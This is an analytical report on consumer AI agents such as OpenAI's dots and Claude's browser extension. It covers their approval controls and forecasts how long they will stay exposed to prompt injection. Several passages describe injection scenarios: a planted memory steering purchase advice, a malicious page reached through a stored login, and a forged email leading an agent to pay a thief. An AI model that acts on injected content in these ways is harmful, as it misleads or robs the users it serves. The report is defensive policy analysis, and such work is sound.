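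ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). That is a rough upper limit on how many people could soon have a dot, though many will never create one. Even a tenth of them would equal Muse's first six weeks.

Dots are gaining new powers at the same time. Since 2 December they have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords, and OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address. People will then be able to copy a dot into an email conversation to arrange a meeting, and everyone else in the conversation will be able to send it text.

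### What the user still has to approve

OpenAI's defaults for dots are fairly strict. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent's browser asks before it opens any new website, and permission to visit a site doesn't cover important actions there. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI also added "a separate check before dots act" (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

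Most of these products let people relax the rules. The table compares the controls on four of them, using documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Product | Cautious setting | Looser setting | What still needs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots' browser | Ask before each new site (default) | Review addresses automatically, or allow every site | Important actions, such as payments |
| Apps connected to ChatGPT | Ask before reading or changing anything | Allow reading, or all low-risk actions | Some higher-risk actions |
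| Claude's Chrome extension | Ask before each action | Allow all actions on a site | Downloads, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Ask before changing anything (default) | Whatever the agent's author chooses | Depends on the author |

The last column matters most for approval fatigue. Someone who tires of approval requests and allows everything on a shopping site will still be asked before Claude enters sensitive information. Because these requests are rarer, she may be more likely to read them. For some of its browser tools, OpenAI also requires the request to come immediately before the agent sends information and to explain what will be sent, where, and why.

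A user approves a saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies. The user is interrupted less often, but if the dot reads a malicious page days later, it may still have access to the account.

Payments have the strictest check. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November, gives the merchant a substitute for the card number, so neither the merchant nor the dot gets the real one. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. A dot therefore can't spend money through the wallet without the user's knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) notes that buyers keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes.

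But confirming a purchase doesn't check the advice behind it. If a planted memory led the dot to recommend an overpriced product, the user would see the right item, the right total and her own card, and would have no reason to refuse. The company also expects to ask less of users. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases.

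### Which habits are likely to help

Microsoft advises people to hover over AI links before clicking, look through their assistant's memories regularly, and ask it to explain suspicious recommendations and give references for them. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords or payment details into a conversation and recommends against letting a dot open every website. Xcelcor, a security news site, suggests letting a dot sign in first to a site where a mistake would do little harm, and leaving the bank for later.

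Hardly any of this advice comes with evidence that people follow it or that it works. The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports only the part of Microsoft's last suggestion about references, which should help people reject wrong answers. An explanation on its own could make a planted recommendation more convincing. The suggestion also assumes that the user is already suspicious, but most people in the advertising experiment had no idea that anything was wrong.

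Users can check an assistant's stored memories regularly, even when they don't suspect a problem. This takes a few minutes, and they should easily recognise that they didn't write an entry naming a company as the best source of financial advice. Before users could do this for dots, OpenAI would have to show them the list of stored memories.

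## How long AI agents and assistants are likely to stay exposed

If AI agents follow the pattern of earlier channels, the vulnerability window for prompt injection has an even chance of closing by about 2039. Better detection and stricter default settings will probably be in place by about 2030, and identity standards and liability rules a year or two later. Protective habits may take decades to form. These dates and all the forecasts below are this reference's estimates as of December 2026.

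### The chance that an open window closes

The survival curve for the ten past episodes gives the share that were still open after a given number of years. Prompt injection has already been open for about 4.2 years, from September 2022 to December 2026, so the forecast should leave out the share of past cases that had closed by that age. The chance that the window closes within $h$ more years is:

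$$P(h) = 1 - \frac{S(t+h)}{S(t)}$$

Here $t$ is 4.2 years and $S(t)$ is 0.90, because only Zoom closed that quickly. $S(14.2)$ is 0.68, so the chance of closing within the next ten years is 1 − 0.68/0.90, or about a quarter. The chance reaches one half in September 2039, 17 years after the first attacks, or in 2042 if caller ID counts as still open.

The curve also puts the chance of closing before September 2032 at zero, which is hard to believe. It is drawn from only ten cases, none of which closed between five weeks and ten years, so it stays flat over that range. A cruder method assumes that an open case has the same chance of closing each year. The ten cases had eight closures in a combined 168 years of observation, or about 4.8 per cent a year, which makes the chance of closing within $h$ years $1 - e^{-0.048h}$. The last column of the table uses the curve again, with every past duration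 halved.

| Chance that the window closes by December | Survival curve | Constant yearly rate | Survival curve, all durations halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0% | 13% | 25% |
| 2031 | 0% | 21% | 50% |
| 2036 | 25% | 38% | 75% |
| 2041 | 50% | 51% | At least 88% |

The first two methods both give roughly an even chance by 2041, but their estimates for the next five years differ. A chance of 10 to 20 per cent by the end of 2031 seems more sensible than zero. Counting from the scam advertisement of December 2025 instead moves the curve's dates about three years later.

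The curve leaves out weaknesses that companies fixed quickly and quietly, but prompt injection has already lasted too long to be one of those.

### Five steps and what would count as reaching them

Exposure can continue after several parts of the defence are in place, so each step needs its own date and test. The last column gives the 80 per cent range: there should be about a one in ten chance that the step comes before it and a one in ten chance that it comes after.

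| Step | What would count | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by providers | In an independent test, attackers who adapt succeed in under 1% of attempts against four of the five most-used agents, whether these write code, browse or control a screen | 2029 | 2027–2037 |
| Restrictive defaults | For a full year, four of the five most-used agents have asked by default before paying anyone or sending private data to someone new | 2030 | 2028–2042 |
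| Standards for identifying agents | Over half of the requests that agents send to websites carry a signature that follows a published standard | 2031 | 2028–2041 |
| Settled liability | In the US, the UK or the EU, binding rules state who bears the loss when a hijacked agent pays a thief, by card or by bank transfer | 2032 | 2028–2043 |
| Protective habits | In a field test, at least 90% of ordinary users refuse harmful requests mixed in with routine ones | 2055 | 2036 to never |

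Each median starts from the lag in the closest past case, adjusted earlier or later for the reasons below. The ranges are judgements because each step has only one or two past cases, too few to calculate a range.

### Detection and default settings

Spam filtering is the closest precedent for detection, because an email provider could install a filter without anyone else's cooperation. About seven years passed between the first large-scale phishing on AOL and Graham's statistical filter of 2002. A lag of the same length starting in September 2022 would end in 2029.

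Anthropic and OpenAI already run checks by default, and some agents come close to passing the test in the table when they browse or control a screen. Agents are harder to protect when they write code, where the strongest adaptive attacker still succeeded in about 13 per cent of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Attackers will also change their methods after a provider passes the test, as they did with spam, so the upper end of the range is well into the 2030s.

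For default settings, AutoRun is a better guide than Zoom because an agent that keeps asking permission is less useful, which also gives companies a commercial reason to relax the rules later. A ten-year delay like AutoRun's would point to 2032. The median estimate is 2030 because OpenAI already makes users confirm purchases through its wallet, and dots ask before they open a new website. Competitors would have to add similar checks, and all the companies would have to keep them for a year while users complain about the interruptions.

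This date is nine years earlier than the curve's date for the whole window, because a cautious default may not work, as Office's macro warnings showed.

### Signing an agent's requests

A shop's website that gets a request to cancel an order may not be able to tell whether it came from the customer's agent or from a thief's. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way to sign such requests:

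1. The company that runs the agent publishes a key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with a matching secret key and includes a line that tells the shop where to find the published one.
3. The shop fetches the published key and checks the signature.

The engineer Thibault Meunier brought the idea to the IETF's web-protocol group in the spring of 2025 and offered a working demonstration in the same message. It has moved slowly since. A draft plan for the working group aimed to send a specification for approval by April 2026. In August, Meunier and Major were still revising their own proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and the group's version, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was still a draft in September.

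Caller ID is the nearest precedent. The American phone industry had its signing standard in 2018, and signatures reached more than half of the calls in TransNexus' sample in 2026, eight years later. The same interval from the spring of 2025 would end in 2033. But the largest carriers were signing 85 per cent of the traffic between them after five years, and agents probably resemble the largest carriers, since a few companies run most of them. Signed web requests also don't cross telephone exchanges that would drop the signature. Both points favour an earlier date, so the median estimate is 2031.

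Signing would do little to stop prompt injection. If a malicious email hijacks a customer's agent, the shop still sees a valid signature on the thief's order, because the agent belongs to the company that signed for it. Signing could help indirectly by letting shops refuse agents that nobody vouches for and letting investigators find out whose agent placed an order, much as call signatures help them trace robocalls.

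The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it started a programme on standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In its March reply to a separate NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members write login standards, described a mismatch between what people expect of agents' identity systems and what developers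 have built.

By late October, NIST had reached the stage of general principles for agent identity management, which it set out in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Even the terms for attacks on agents and their remedies are unsettled. NIST (2026) published a draft list of them in November, with comments open until 18 December.

The identity project is also meant only for agents that an organisation runs itself, not for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may cover those, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Outside agents are the ones a shop or a bank most needs to identify, so NIST could finish its work on time and still leave that problem to the IETF and the payment companies.

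### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Suppose a customer tells her AI agent to pay the builder's latest invoice, and a forged email leads it to send £2,000 to a thief. She authorised the agent and the purpose, but not this payee. British banks spent years distinguishing authorised payments from unauthorised ones, and this payment doesn't fit either category well.

The loss could fall on her, her bank, the thief's bank or the company that runs the agent. Which?'s argument about bank transfers supports making the agent's company bear at least a share of the loss, because only that company can make the agent harder to fool. The company could reply that it doesn't control which bank opened the thief's account. If it had to bear losses, it might also restrict its agent so heavily that few people would want it.

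Card payments may be the first area to get standards for AI agents. When someone buys online, the card network treats the card as "not present", and the shop usually bears the loss if the cardholder proves fraud. Extra identity checks can shift that loss to the bank that issued the card. Purchases by agents also count as "not present" by default, but without that shift, according to *Know Your Agent* (2026) by the trend-watching service Shaping Tomorrow. The service expects Visa, Mastercard and Google to settle their own standards between 2026 and 2028, before regulators act.

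State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes the more specific forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases by the report's 2027 edition. Since 2018, 33 of the report's 69 graded predictions have come fully true, but only 2 of the 10 in the latest round did, so a 20 to 50 per cent chance would be a fair starting estimate. The same list also predicts a state law that would make businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. Such a law would give businesses a strong reason to want signed requests, because they would have to work out which agents really represent their customers.

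A card rule would still cover only half of the step, because bank transfers don't pass through the card networks. Britain took 12 years to make refunds for scam transfers compulsory, and a similar pace would lead to 2034. The median estimate is 2032, two years earlier, because card networks can change their rules by contract and regulators could copy a working card rule. If no network has a rule by the end of 2028, moving the estimate earlier was probably a mistake.

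The payments industry seems to be treating identity and liability as connected problems, which makes sense because a network can hardly assign blame for a purchase without knowing which agent made it. Visa and Mastercard both expected digital identity tools to become a main focus in 2026, according to Payments Dive. But the consultancy Forrester's *Predictions 2026* said the industry was only beginning to work out how to handle consent, authorisation and disputes.

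### Why habits come last

No past case that depended on users' habits has closed. Phishing has been open for 31 years, and the same lag would keep this step open until at least 2053. The median of 2055 is only two years later, so it may be optimistic.

Surveys show some caution about letting agents handle money. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) found that 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to saved payment details. Forrester found in March 2025 that 24 per cent of American adults who use the internet trusted AI to make routine purchases. This reluctance limits the damage for now, but it will probably fade, because most consumers in Visa's survey said they would let agents buy things given the right guardrails, and people tend to relax with a product that has worked well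 for months. It also differs from the habit in the table, which is noticing a harmful request after deciding to use the agent.

Product design could help. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* reports that in August 2026 NIST staff advised keeping human approval for rare steps with serious consequences. It says a developer whose agent asks about every action has built "a pop-up farm". If agents asked only a few times a month, users might read each request, and the 90 per cent test could become realistic in the 2030s. But companies may instead remove most requests, and then nobody would develop the habit of reading them. This possibility is the main reason the range has no upper end.

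### Reasons to expect a faster response

Most consumer agents run on their developers' own servers, so a company can change how they behave overnight, as Zoom did with its account settings, whereas AT&T had to replace equipment in hundreds of buildings. A few companies also run most of the agents people use, so an agreement among five of them would protect more people than any agreement among thousands of small phone companies could.

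AI can also find weaknesses far faster than people can. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic sells the model and chose which results to mention, but customers can count the patches in a release themselves. A provider could use the same kind of tool to attack its own agent thousands of times before releasing it.

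These arguments apply mainly to detection and defaults, which providers control. They apply much less to liability, where banks, card networks and regulators all have to agree, and hardly at all to habits.

### Reasons to expect a slower one

Finding flaws doesn't repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the counts:

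| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| **Total** | **7,349** |

Maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 more as fixed. At that pace, the remaining repairs would take more than fifty years.

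The count had improved by 30 November, when Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the same total for flaws disclosed by 2 November, so these are probably the same reports. Either maintainers fixed several hundred flaws in four weeks, or Anthropic caught up on confirming repairs the maintainers had already made.

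The backlog also somewhat overstates the danger. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers are known to have used two. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), which partly defends the project, points out that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software.

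The main constraint is the number of people available to check and fix flaws. On 8 October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It now lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the work to volunteers. SecurityPal (2026), a company that handles security reviews, says large firms have been repairing their own code quickly but volunteer projects have not.

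Agents depend on software their provider controls and on software it doesn't. OpenAI can update the model and the browser behind a dot, but the dot also visits other people's websites and may use connecting software maintained by others. The ledger is therefore a poor guide to how fast a provider will improve its own checks, though it is a better guide to how fast the websites and software around the agent will improve.

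Faster discovery also helps less with prompt injection than with ordinary flaws. A flaw in cURL goes away once the maintainer corrects the code and users install the update, but prompt injection may have no complete fix.

Products may also change faster than norms can settle. Dots gained the ability to sign in with saved passwords about nine weeks after their launch. Users who had just learned what their dots could safely do had to learn again, and so did anyone writing rules about them. Telephone customers and regulators never had to keep up with changes that fast.

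Specialists can't say in general whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an advantage on each side of cyber conflict and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Two of the arguments apply directly to agents. One is that defenders choose the terrain, since a provider decides which tools an agent has and when it may use them. The other is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. The more powers an agent has, the weaker the first argument becomes and the stronger the second.

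### Is history any guide?

AI has repeatedly moved faster than forecasters expected, so lags from the age of telephone exchanges may be too long for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd thinks it did so in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

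Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests it checked. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybersecurity is the most relevant subject to how long agents stay exposed, but the error doesn't favour attackers or defenders, since the same skills help both.

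In Todd's scoring, he and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. AI became much more capable while most of the economy carried on as before, and adaptation lags depend on both AI capabilities and change in the wider economy. Detection depends heavily on what AI can do, so Todd's results are a reason to put more weight on the early part of its range. Liability rules depend on consultations, contracts and court cases, which better models have not obviously made faster. Todd's results also cover only eighteen months, and these institutions usually take a decade to adapt.

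So the record of AI forecasts is a good reason to widen the ranges towards earlier dates, but not a strong one for discarding the past cases. Those cases mostly show how long companies, governments and users took to act once a defence was possible. AT&T, for example, was running a separate signalling channel between New York and Philadelphia in the 1920s, long before the first blue box, but didn't start converting the wider network until 1976.

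### How far the dates move

For each step, the table gives one date based on the full lag in the closest case, one based on half that lag, and one based on another plausible case. Most lags start in September 2022. Those for identity standards start in the spring of 2025, when Meunier presented his proposals, and that presentation is compared with the first publication of the earlier standards.

| Step | Closest case | Date | Lag halved | Another case | Date |
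|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spam filters, 7 years | 2029 | 2026 | Fraud detection in AT&T's billing, 13 years | 2035 |
| Defaults | AutoRun, 10 years | 2032 | 2027 | Office macros, 27 years | 2049 |
| Identity standards | Caller ID signing, 8 years | 2033 | 2029 | Email authentication, 10 years | 2035 |
| Liability | British refunds, 12 years | 2034 | 2028 | Duty to sign calls, 17 years | 2039 |
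| Habits | Phishing, over 31 years | After 2053 | After 2038 | Cloned voices, over 7 years | After 2029 |

Halving every lag moves the first four steps three to six years earlier, to between 2026 and 2029. Choosing a different historical comparison can change the dates more. If Microsoft's handling of macros is a better guide to agents than its handling of AutoRun, restrictive defaults move from 2032 to 2049. The macro comparison is worrying because business customers relied on macros and objected when Microsoft blocked them, and many businesses will soon rely on agents in the same way. But Microsoft took years to block macros partly because people who caught viruses rarely blamed Word, whereas someone whose agent empties her bank account will know which company is responsible.

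The estimate for identity standards changes least, by two years, because email and caller ID took about the same time to go from a first specification to having half of their traffic signed. With only two cases, the similarity could be luck.

The halfway points of earlier lags provide evidence on whether agents are moving at twice the historical speed. The halfway point for spam filters came in early 2026, and no group of leading providers had passed the detection test by then, which counts slightly against the faster schedule. The halfway point for AutoRun comes in September 2027. If most popular agents have strict defaults by then and their makers are not loosening them, the later dates in the table will start to look too pessimistic.
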